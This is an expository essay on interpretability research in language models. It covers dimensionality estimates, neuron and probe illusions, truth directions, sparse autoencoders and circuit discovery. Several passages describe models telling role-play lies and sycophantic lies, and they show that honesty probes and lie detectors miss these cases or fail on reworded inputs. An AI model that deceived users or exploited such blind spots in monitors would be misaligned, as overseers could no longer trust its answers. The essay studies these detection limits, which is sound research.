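Measurements on more varied text also give small numbers, but most are of intrinsic dimensionality. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models with 6.5 to 8 billion weights and 4,096 activations per token. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three collections (books, web text and Wikipedia articles) and analysed the activations at the last token of each sequence.

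Their method compares distances between neighbouring points. In a space of d dimensions, the number of points within a given distance grows as that distance to the power d. To include twice as many neighbours, the distance must increase by about 41% in two dimensions but only 7% in ten, so the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller one gives an estimate of d.

Cheng and colleagues estimated dimensionalities on the order of ten, hundreds of times smaller than the number of activations. In every model, the estimates rose to a peak partway through the layers and then fell. The peak largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words, and it was absent in untrained models. The shuffled collections had the same number of sequences and word frequencies, so the number of prompts can't explain the difference, which depends on what a trained model does with coherent text.

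Newer studies have found broadly similar results. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) found the same mid-layer peak using 50,000 sequences of 100 words from Wikipedia. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 dimensions in six models with between 768 and 2,048 activations per token. The peak barely changed with the size of the state space and never exceeded about 3% of the available dimensions.

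Activations with an intrinsic dimensionality of 20 could spread along hundreds of linear directions. The prompt-count bound and the NTC limit only the number of linear directions, so intrinsic dimensionality results neither confirm nor contradict them.

Intrinsic dimensionality also doesn't clearly separate broad inputs from narrow ones. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values of 5 to 38 for text classification and multiple-choice questions, a range that includes the peaks of 19 to 22. The studies used different models and settings, so the overlap is hard to interpret.

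In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) tested eight language models on 10,000 text samples each time, varying the number of different nouns at the end of the samples from one to 10,000. As the number of nouns grew, the estimated dimensionality first fell, then rose and levelled off.

Activations for the same word tend to cluster together. If a dimensionality estimate uses the nearest k neighbours and each noun appears more than k times, the neighbours are mostly other uses of the same noun, so the estimate describes how one word varies with its context. If each noun appears fewer than k times, some neighbours must be other nouns, and the estimate begins to describe how different words are arranged. With N samples, this change begins at N/k nouns, which is about 78 for 10,000 samples and 128 neighbours.

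Osman and colleagues' comparison of nouns and prepositions shows how much the choice of samples can affect estimates of intrinsic dimensionality. Nouns at first appeared to have the higher dimensionality. But the samples contained more than 2,600 different nouns, each used about four times, and only about 43 prepositions, each used more than 200 times. With 128 neighbours, the estimate for nouns compared different words, while the estimate for prepositions mostly compared uses of the same word. When the researchers used 25 words of each type, with 400 uses of each word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

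Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue from theory and experiments that the common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimensionality of a network's activations. The mid-layer peak may still describe how layers differ, since Osman and colleagues found it both within single words and across many. But a figure such as 20 is not a reliable count of the variables a model uses.

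A more direct test of the task-simplicity argument would measure the participation ratio in one model while the prompts become more varied, from a single template to many kinds of text. Researchers would keep the number of prompts, the layer and the token position the same, and check that no single activation dominates. This is much easier with a language model than with a monkey, because the model doesn't tire or learn during the experiment and every unit can be recorded. If the ratio stopped rising well below both the number of prompts and the number of activations, the limit would probably lie in the network.

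## Language-model neurons and directions that look simple on narrow data

Researchers can also misjudge what part of a network represents when they test it on a narrow set of inputs. The best-known demonstrations date from 2021 to 2024 and used models that are now old, small or both, so their numbers don't describe current models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found related problems in newer and larger models.

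### One neuron, several meanings

A common way to interpret a unit in a language model is to run the model on many sentences, pick out the ones that activate the unit most, and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT, a 2018 language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT places a marker at the start of every sentence, and they represented the sentence by the 768 final-layer activations at that marker. They call each activation a neuron.

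The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with a date and described a historical event. The sentences from online novels described a character taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each collection would have suggested a clear interpretation if the researchers had used it alone.

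To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues took 624,712 sentences from four collections. They picked neurons at random and found the ten sentences in a collection that activated each one most. They did the same for random directions in state space, which are randomly weighted sums of all 768 activations. Two annotators then looked for a pattern in each set of ten, without knowing how the researchers had chosen the sentences.

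| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sets of sentences rarely showed any. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that BERT uses that neuron for a particular concept. The patterns also changed with the text, and neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections.

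Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the sentence collections occupying different regions of state space. A simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from. Within each region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and share a topic. This can happen even if moving along the direction doesn't generally lead to sentences more related to that topic.

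As a check, the researchers scored how much the top sentences resembled their nearest neighbours. Sets with a pattern averaged 0.026, compared with 0.010 for sets without one. The difference supports their explanation, although both scores are low on a scale that runs to 1. Annotators disagreed about what counted as a pattern, and the most generous found nearly three times as many per direction as the strictest.

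Some directions in BERT kept their meaning across collections, but most of the trends visible in one collection did not hold across all four. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. About 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four collections, compared with about 0.06% expected if the trends in different collections were unrelated.

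Researchers now often train a classifier to find a direction instead of inspecting single neurons, but a trained direction can depend just as heavily on the text. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examines a direction meant to capture honesty in five types of language model. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. The direction scored at least 0.9997 on questions worded like the ones used to find it, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased questions.

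### Deleting the smaller components

Neuroscientists who keep only the leading principal components of a recording usually can't check how the animal would behave without the others. In an artificial network, researchers can remove the other components and run the network again. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) does this with small language models trained to complete sequences of nested brackets.

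The training sequences contained 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket still open. In these two-layer models, an attention head in the second layer was mostly responsible for finding this bracket. An attention head determines how much information the model draws from each earlier position. It computes a list of numbers, called a query, for the current position and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier position. In these models, the query is 32 numbers long.

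The researchers collected the keys and queries for 1,000 training sequences. They used singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to find the directions along which these vectors varied most. They then projected every key and query onto the top few directions before the head compared them.

On sequences with familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, a reduced model that kept only four of the 32 dimensions made the same prediction as the full model nearly every time. On unfamiliar arrangements, the full model was still almost perfect, but the reduced model often disagreed with it. On sequences nested more than ten deep, the full model was right about 75% of the time. Even with eight dimensions, the reduced model did poorly on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the full model got right.

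The leading directions seem to have captured the parity of a bracket's depth (whether it was odd or even) better than the depth itself. When the reduced model made errors on unfamiliar arrangements, it usually attended to a position an even number of places from the correct one. This rough information was evidently enough for familiar sequences.

Replacing each key and query with the centre of a cluster of similar ones caused the same kind of failure. Making the head take information only from its best match, a simplification that did not depend on any data, had the opposite effect. The simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeply nested sequences, so someone who studied only that version would overestimate how well the original generalises.

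Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java code, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They reduced the number of dimensions in the keys and queries of one attention head at a time. The reduced models matched the originals less well in the new languages. The gap was largest for a head that helps copy words from earlier in the code. When that head kept 16 of its 64 dimensions, the reduced model agreed with the original on repeated words 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. These figures count only characters the original model predicted correctly.

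A researcher would have known from the 75% that this reduction was losing something important. The bracket result is more worrying because the reduced model seemed almost perfect until the inputs changed. The gaps were smaller for spaces and standard Java keywords, and there was no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting than those in training.

Friedman and colleagues compare their results to research on the retina. Some retinal neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so experiments with simple bars and grids could not have revealed their function. The researchers suggest that fitting the reduction to more varied data might close some of the gaps. But even with broad data, PCA might discard weak directions that matter, as it can in neural recordings.

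Their models were tiny by current standards. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, report a related result from Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. They trained linear probes, which are classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the activations, to separate true statements from false ones. Each probe's weights define a direction in state space. They wanted to predict how well a probe trained on one kind of statement would work on another kind by comparing the directions of probes trained on each.

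The ordinary angle between the two directions explained 56% of the variation in performance. A measure that took account of how the new data varied explained 98%. If w_A and w_B are the two lists of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the new data, this measure is

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Suppose probe A has weights of 1 and 0, and probe B has weights of 1 and 1. On data with a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, their similarity is 0.995, so they are nearly interchangeable. On data with a variance of 100 along both axes, their similarity falls to 0.71. An analyst who keeps only the strongest direction in the first dataset reduces probe B to probe A, which makes almost no difference on that dataset but loses a substantial part of probe B on the second.

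### How many directions separate true from false?

If a language model represented truth along a single direction, researchers might use that direction to detect when the model's output was false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such a direction in LLaMA-2, an earlier Meta model family. They wrote statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and recorded the activations at the full stop. In the models with 13 and 70 billion weights, true and false statements separated clearly along the top two principal components. The separation was partly by design, because the statements in each dataset varied little except in whether they were true.

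Their other evidence was stronger. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The researchers also shifted the activations of false statements along a probe's direction to see whether the model would label them true. Shifting along a direction based on statements about cities and their negations moved the 13-billion-weight model 85% of the way from its usual response to false statements about Spanish words to its usual response to true ones.

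But at one layer of this model, ordinary statements about cities separated along one direction and negated statements along another, roughly perpendicular to the first.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such results with two directions, which they found in Llama 3 8B and several other models. The general direction, G, points from false to true for all statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, P, does the same for affirmative statements but runs the opposite way for negated ones. The activations for a statement are then approximately

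a = μ + τG + τpP

where μ is the average for statements of that kind on that topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In the table, G and P are perpendicular, each has a length of 1, and μ has been subtracted.

| Statement | Position along G | Position along P | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
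| Paris is in Australia (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The two affirmative statements lie on a diagonal line, so their participation ratio is 1. If G and P are equally long, the participation ratio for all four statements is 2. A probe trained only on the affirmative statements would probably follow the diagonal, adding the positions along G and P. It would separate the affirmative statements perfectly but score both negated statements zero. If P were twice as long as G, a probe along the new diagonal would score the false negated statement 3 and the true one −3, so it would classify both wrongly. Position along G classifies all four statements correctly, but the affirmative statements alone give no reason to prefer G to the diagonal.

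For each of six topics, Bürger and colleagues averaged Llama 3 8B's activations separately for true and false statements, after subtracting the topic's mean. For affirmative statements, one principal component explained about 60% of the variance in these averages. When they added negated statements, two components stood out. The wider set revealed a dimension that the narrower set had hidden, as the task-simplicity argument predicts. Adding German translations or statements joined by "and" or "or" did not reveal a third dimension.

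These two components explained only about 10% of the variance before averaging, so they describe what distinguishes true from false statements rather than the activations as a whole. Bürger and colleagues could still distinguish true from false statements about cities after removing both directions, but the remaining signal did not generalize to other topics. They conclude that truth takes up at least two dimensions and that other kinds of statement might reveal more dimensions.

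Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that even the second dimension depends on the layer examined. They measured the share of truth-related variance along each direction at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% and G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, G dominated and P's share shrank. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing.

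Probes failed by more on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so a linear probe could still read the answer, but from a different direction. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did poorly on sums with two or three. For simple facts, just asking the model whether the statement was correct made the probe's direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. The harder statements were also longer, and the researchers could not rule out an effect of length.

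*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) likewise found that probes generally fail on new tasks, although probes trained on one set of factual questions worked on others. The paper presents this as evidence against a universial representation of truth. That conclusion may be too strong because, as the table above shows, a probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones even when a direction that works for both exists.

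Ying and colleagues found an example of this in Llama 3.3 70B. Their probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and facts about fictional worlds. But the probes' AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one.

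They also found several perpendicular directions that each separated true from false across all the datasets, and others that worked in only one domain. Two dimensions would therefore be too few to describe everything in this model that distinguishes truth from falsehood. They chose how many directions to extract, so their results don't show how many there are in total.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy network on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false. Telling true statements from false ones helped the network predict what came next, and it learned to separate them linearly. This is one way a general truth direction could arise, but real training text contains many other patterns that could produce narrower directions.

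### Do sparse autoencoders avoid the problem?

Probes depend on a labelled dataset that someone has designed. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, and researchers can train them on activations from a wide range of text. In the standard form, which *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) sets out, an encoder converts the activations h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder uses z to reconstruct the activations:

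z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ keeps the strengths nonnegative and helps make most of them zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h, often with a penalty for using too many features.

Researchers are less likely to repeat the error with neuron 221 if they train the dictionary on broad text and look at a feature's strongest examples across novels, encyclopaedias and web forums. But the dictionary is still fitted to a sample of text, and features common in that sample have more influence on it.

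Suppose a rare feature occurs at one token in a million, and leaving it out of the dictionary adds 100 to the squared error at that token. This adds 0.0001 to the average squared error per token. If using the same dictionary entry for a common feature would reduce the error by 0.1 at one token in a hundred, the average would fall by 0.001, so training would assign the entry to the common feature. In specialised text where the rare feature occurred at one token in a thousand, leaving it out would add 0.1 to the average, and training would assign the entry to the rare feature.

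Curved features could make this worse. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that an autoencoder can slightly reduce its error by covering a circle with more dictionary entries, each active on a short arc, which may leave fewer entries for rarer features. In one example, 24 entries covered a circle that spans only two linear directions, so the size of a dictionary is a poor guide to how many separate things a model represents.

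Dictionaries also vary when the data stay the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization. Among autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across initializations. Some designs were more stable than others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of breaking up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

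*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that more data makes the features more reproducible. It also found that an autoencoder needs less data to reconstruct activations well than to learn features that a second autoencoder would also find. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are reproducible. Similarly, the reduced bracket model's accurate predictions on familiar sequences were weak evidence that it worked like the original.

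These comparisons changed the starting point or the amount of data, so they don't show how much a dictionary depends on the kind of text. Researchers could test this by training one autoencoder on legal documents and another on computer code, using the same language model. They would also need to train two autoencoders on the same text as a baseline. If those two shared only 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between the legal and code autoencoders would be no evidence that the kind of text mattered.

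### Claims about a stated domain

A direction that works only for certain inputs can still be a real finding about a model. Marks and Tegmark limited their claim to simple, uncontroversial factual statements and listed related ideas they had not studied, such as deception. The later failures on counting and sycophancy don't contradict that claim. Similarly, a neuroscientist can describe how motor cortex behaves during reaching without claiming that it behaves the same way during climbing.

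Domain-specific truth directions may even be closer to what a model uses than the general direction, which classifies the widest range of statements. Ying and colleagues added both kinds of direction to the activations of Llama 8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions. Domain-specific directions widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the correct answer and an incorrect one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. The effects were small, and the domain-specific directions had an advantage because the questions resembled the data behind most of them.

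This defence works only if researchers know where the domain ends. The honesty direction had near-perfect scores, and researchers discovered how narrow its domain was only when it failed on reworded questions. For the same reason, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

The boundary matters most when someone uses a direction in practice. Bürger and colleagues trained a lie detector on simple factual statements, and it was 94% accurate on 104 clear-cut lies and honest answers that Llama 3 8B gave in role-play scenarios. That is a good reason to use the detector on similar conversations, but not to rely on it to catch sycophancy, where Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance.

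## Do circuits found on narrow prompts hold on wider ones?

Besides individual neurons and directions, interpretability researchers look for the whole set of parts of a language model that produces a behaviour, which they call a circuit. They usually search for it with a few sentence templates, so a circuit could look small and simple only because the prompts were so similar.

### How researchers find a circuit

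In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) carried out one of the best-known searches for a circuit. They studied indirect-object identification, which GPT-2 small performs reliably. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They wrote 15 templates for such sentences and filled them with random names, places and objects.

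A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. To find the ones that mattered, the researchers ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with the output that head gave on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. No name is repeated in that second sentence, so it has no right answer. If the logit difference fell, the head's original output had contributed to the right answer. The researchers began with the heads that affect the prediction directly, then looked for the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input.

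The search produced a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others steer attention away from both mentions of "John", and a last group copies the other name, which still receives attention, to the output.

The researchers tested this account by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over three-name sentences from the same template. The circuit then reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference.

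The circuit evidently lacks some of the model's ways of doing the task, and the 87% figure isn't the share of relevant parts found. When the researchers disabled all three main name-copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They also removed the same sets of heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should harm both equally if the circuit is complete. For some sets, the two results differed by as much as 3.09, almost the whole original effect.

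### What a narrow comparison leaves out

Replacing a head's output with its average removes only what varies between prompts. If the output is 5 on every prompt, the average is also 5, so the replacement changes nothing and the head looks irrelevant, even if the model depends on it. The head's importance would show up only on a wider set of prompts that included some with a different output. A dimension count misses features that are equally strong in every prompt for the same reason.

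The logit difference narrows the question further, because any equal increase in both names' logits cancels out. The circuit therefore helps explain why GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", but not why it predicts a name at all.

The number of prompts limits the number of dimensions, but not the size of a circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. The circuits for this task in GPT-2 small average 85 nodes and 154 connections, so one sentence is enough to involve much of the model. A narrow prompt set mainly affects which components seem to matter.

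### Early tests on GPT-2

The first tests of whether the circuit holds on wider prompts used GPT-2 models, which are very small by current standards. In one test, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the right name again. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning the wrong name a third time did not have this effect. The weakness was predictable from the circuit, but the three-step description was incomplete. A model that only dropped repeated names would have had no basis for choosing between two of them, and this one still chose correctly 77% of the time.

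In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit as well as the model on such prompts. They inserted "Mary was happy" before the final sentence, and in a longer version added another sentence about Mary. They then repeated the circuit search on each type of prompt. The table shows the logit differences.

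| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the longest prompts, the original circuit's logit difference was 2.6 times that of the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way the circuit was tested. The original circuit has a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary", because the original prompts never contained one. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, so those heads receive no information that "Mary" is repeated too. The circuit therefore suppresses only "John" and gets the right answer for a reason that doesn't apply to the full model.

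The new circuits used the same 26 heads as the original. Each extra mention of the right name added ten connections, raising the total from 110 to 120 and then 130. The set of components therefore generalised better than the description of what they did. In the full model, the heads that suppress names receive signals about both repeated names, and it is only partly clear how the model selects between them. One early head favours whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right one.

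These prompts still concern two people and a gift. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used GPT-2 medium, a larger model, to compare the name task with one where the prompt lists three coloured objects and the model must give the colour of one. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 mattered for both. The main difference is that the name circuit steers attention away from a wrong answer, while the colour circuit steers it towards the right one.

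GPT-2 medium answered 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the name circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is good evidence that the heads can do the same job in a new setting, although the model wasn't using them that way before the adjustment. Both tasks require copying one item from a short list, so the overlap may not extend to very different tasks. The published circuit for a number-comparison task in GPT-2 small shares almost nothing with the name circuit.

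A circuit's score also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model, a step called ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes in this step have large effects on the score. They conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the choice of ablation. The prompts with two mentions of "Mary" are an example, because ablation made the task easier for the circuit than for the full model. The 87% score was also measured on particular prompts with a particular kind of ablation.

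### Why researchers use narrow prompts anyway

Wang and colleagues compare their task to a model organism, which biologists study closely because the findings often apply to other species. Narrow prompts also make causal tests much easier to interpret. If two sentences differ only in their names, any difference in the output must come from the names. Two passages of ordinary text would also differ in length, grammar and topic, and swapping activations between them would change all of these. Even with 15 similar templates, they had to average activations separately for each one, because a given position in the sentence could hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

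A precise account of a narrow behaviour is also easier to prove wrong. Adding "Mary was happy" was an informative test only because the three-step description predicted that the model would fail. The test could not have refuted a vague claim that some heads "help with names".

Toy tasks can provide a known answer for checking a method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of the networks, and the researchers' circuit-finding method detected the difference. This makes it more credible when the same method finds no difference in a language model.

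Makou and colleagues describe work in which Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in small networks trained on simple logical functions. Several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, so a perfect score did not show that a circuit was the only explanation.

These are good reasons to begin with narrow prompts, but they don't justify calling the result "the" circuit for a task. All the original templates introduce two people and then have one give something to the other. A low component count may show only that this kind of sentence needs few components. Other sentences that require the same inference may use more components or different ones.

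### One prompt at a time in a larger model

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of a much more capable system, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company had released commercially in October 2024. They trained a second network to approximate what the model's neurons compute, using 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They then drew attribution graphs, each showing how the features active on a single prompt influence one another and the output. They simplified each graph by removing weak connections and grouping similar features by hand, and tested the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

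For example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths like these for almost every prompt they investigated.

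"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" tried, though the share is hard to quantify. The paper presents its published examples, which are successes, as proof that a mechanism exists in a particular context. In a summary of the work, Anthropic adds that even on short, simple prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. A narrow prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism. Much of the simplicity of the published diagrams comes from pruning and grouping.

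It is also hard to tell how widely these mechanisms apply. In one example, the model seemed to choose a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the second network lacked the relevant features. Two prompts that activate the same features probably share a mechanism, but different features could also do the same job, so the researchers treat the amount of generalisation they find as a lower limit.

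Makou and colleagues cite a survey by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), among works that question whether a search for a circuit should return a single answer.

### Tests across varied prompts in 2026

Franco and colleagues have since compared circuits for indirect-object identification across many prompts, using both orders of the names and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they fell into smaller groups according to the wording.

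One of the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small appeared in both groups but received different signals. When the right name came second, several earlier heads marked it as the second item of a pair. When it came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A diagram that includes only which heads take part would not show this difference. The descriptions of the signals are tentative, because another language model wrote and graded them.

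*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that wording also affects which circuit is found for number comparison and subject-verb agreement. The paper measures overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

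Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. But if new templates kept falling into the same two groups, two circuits might be enough, however many templates there were.

They also tested whether networks trained to have few non-zero weights would use one circuit for all wordings. The circuits for different wordings did overlap more, but in one comparison the overlap between circuits for different tasks increased by a similar amount. This may simply be because the networks had fewer components to choose from.

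Low overlap doesn't prove that two circuits work differently. Makou and colleagues varied how common the words in a prompt were while keeping its structure the same. Each prompt was a random word sequence that began to repeat, and the model had to copy the next word from the first occurrence. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest, with 1.4 billion weights, circuits from different frequency ranges had an average overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.366. Repeated searches within the same range gave only 0.385, so most of the mismatch came from the search procedure.

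Connections found in only one frequency range were also useful in the others. When added to the core common to all ranges, they improved accuracy in other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as in their own. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most ranges were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The circuits seemed to perform the same computation even though some of their connections differed.

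This result doesn't overturn Wu and colleagues' finding, because changing how common a word is isn't the same as changing a sentence's structure. Circuits also agree closely within their template groups, so search noise is unlikely to explain the gap between groups. But their evidence is mostly about which connections the circuits contain. They do report a case in which an intervention based on another sentence's circuit was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular ones. More tests of this kind would show how often differences in structure matter.

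*CircuitSteer* (2026) provides another reason to be careful when interpreting overlap between circuits. The paper reports keeping the target prompts fixed and changing only the contrast prompts. For one behaviour, the overlap in connections fell as low as 0.07, yet interventions based on the circuits had similar effects. For sycophancy, the search failed unless the contrast prompts were also multiple-choice questions.

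Some circuits still work when prompts are reworded. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for verb agreement that scored 83% on its original template, in which another noun separates the subject from the verb. The circuit scored between 81% and 88% on most altered versions and also worked on other templates and natural sentences, but it failed when the researchers added an adverb just before the verb.

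### Checks that a study can report

Researchers can set aside some prompt templates during the search and test the finished circuit on them. They should report the circuit's and the model's scores for each template, because averages can hide failures. If a circuit reproduces 129% of the model's effect on one template and 71% on another, the average is 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either template.

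Testing circuits in both directions is also useful, because they can transfer better one way than the other. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

The report should also state the method of ablation and exactly what the test left intact. Some tests keep every outgoing connection from a selected component, even those the search rejected. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

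A second check is to add templates one at a time and plot the total number of distinct components and connections found. If the curve levels off, the original prompts were probably broad enough for the kinds of wording tested. If it keeps rising, the first circuit was small partly because the prompt set was small. The increase from 110 to 130 connections in GPT-2 small is a limited example because it covers only two changes to one task. Those connections were also specific to positions in the text, so there were more of them to find in a longer prompt.

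Search noise can make this curve rise even when the prompts stay the same. If two circuits each have n connections and a Jaccard index of J, together they contain

2n / (1 + J)

different connections. With the index of 0.385 from repeated searches in the largest Pythia model, a second search adds about 44% to the total without any new kind of prompt. With the index of 0.366 for different frequency ranges, it adds about 46%. Nearly all the growth would therefore be noise. Researchers can measure this by repeating the search on fresh prompts from the same template, and can reduce it by keeping only connections that appear in most runs.

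A third check is to compare a circuit with random ones. Makou and colleagues did this for 75 circuits, using 100 random sets with the same number of connections for each, and the real circuit always performed better. Overlap between circuits also needs a random baseline, because larger circuits share more connections by chance. If two random circuits each contain a fraction p of a model's connections, their expected Jaccard index is about p/(2 − p). This is 0.014 for circuits with 2.8% of the connections, as in the largest Pythia model, and 0.18 for circuits with 31%, as in the smallest.

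Outperforming a random set of connections is a fairly easy test, since many such sets won't form a working path from input to output. A circuit of the same size from an unrelated task would be a harder comparison.
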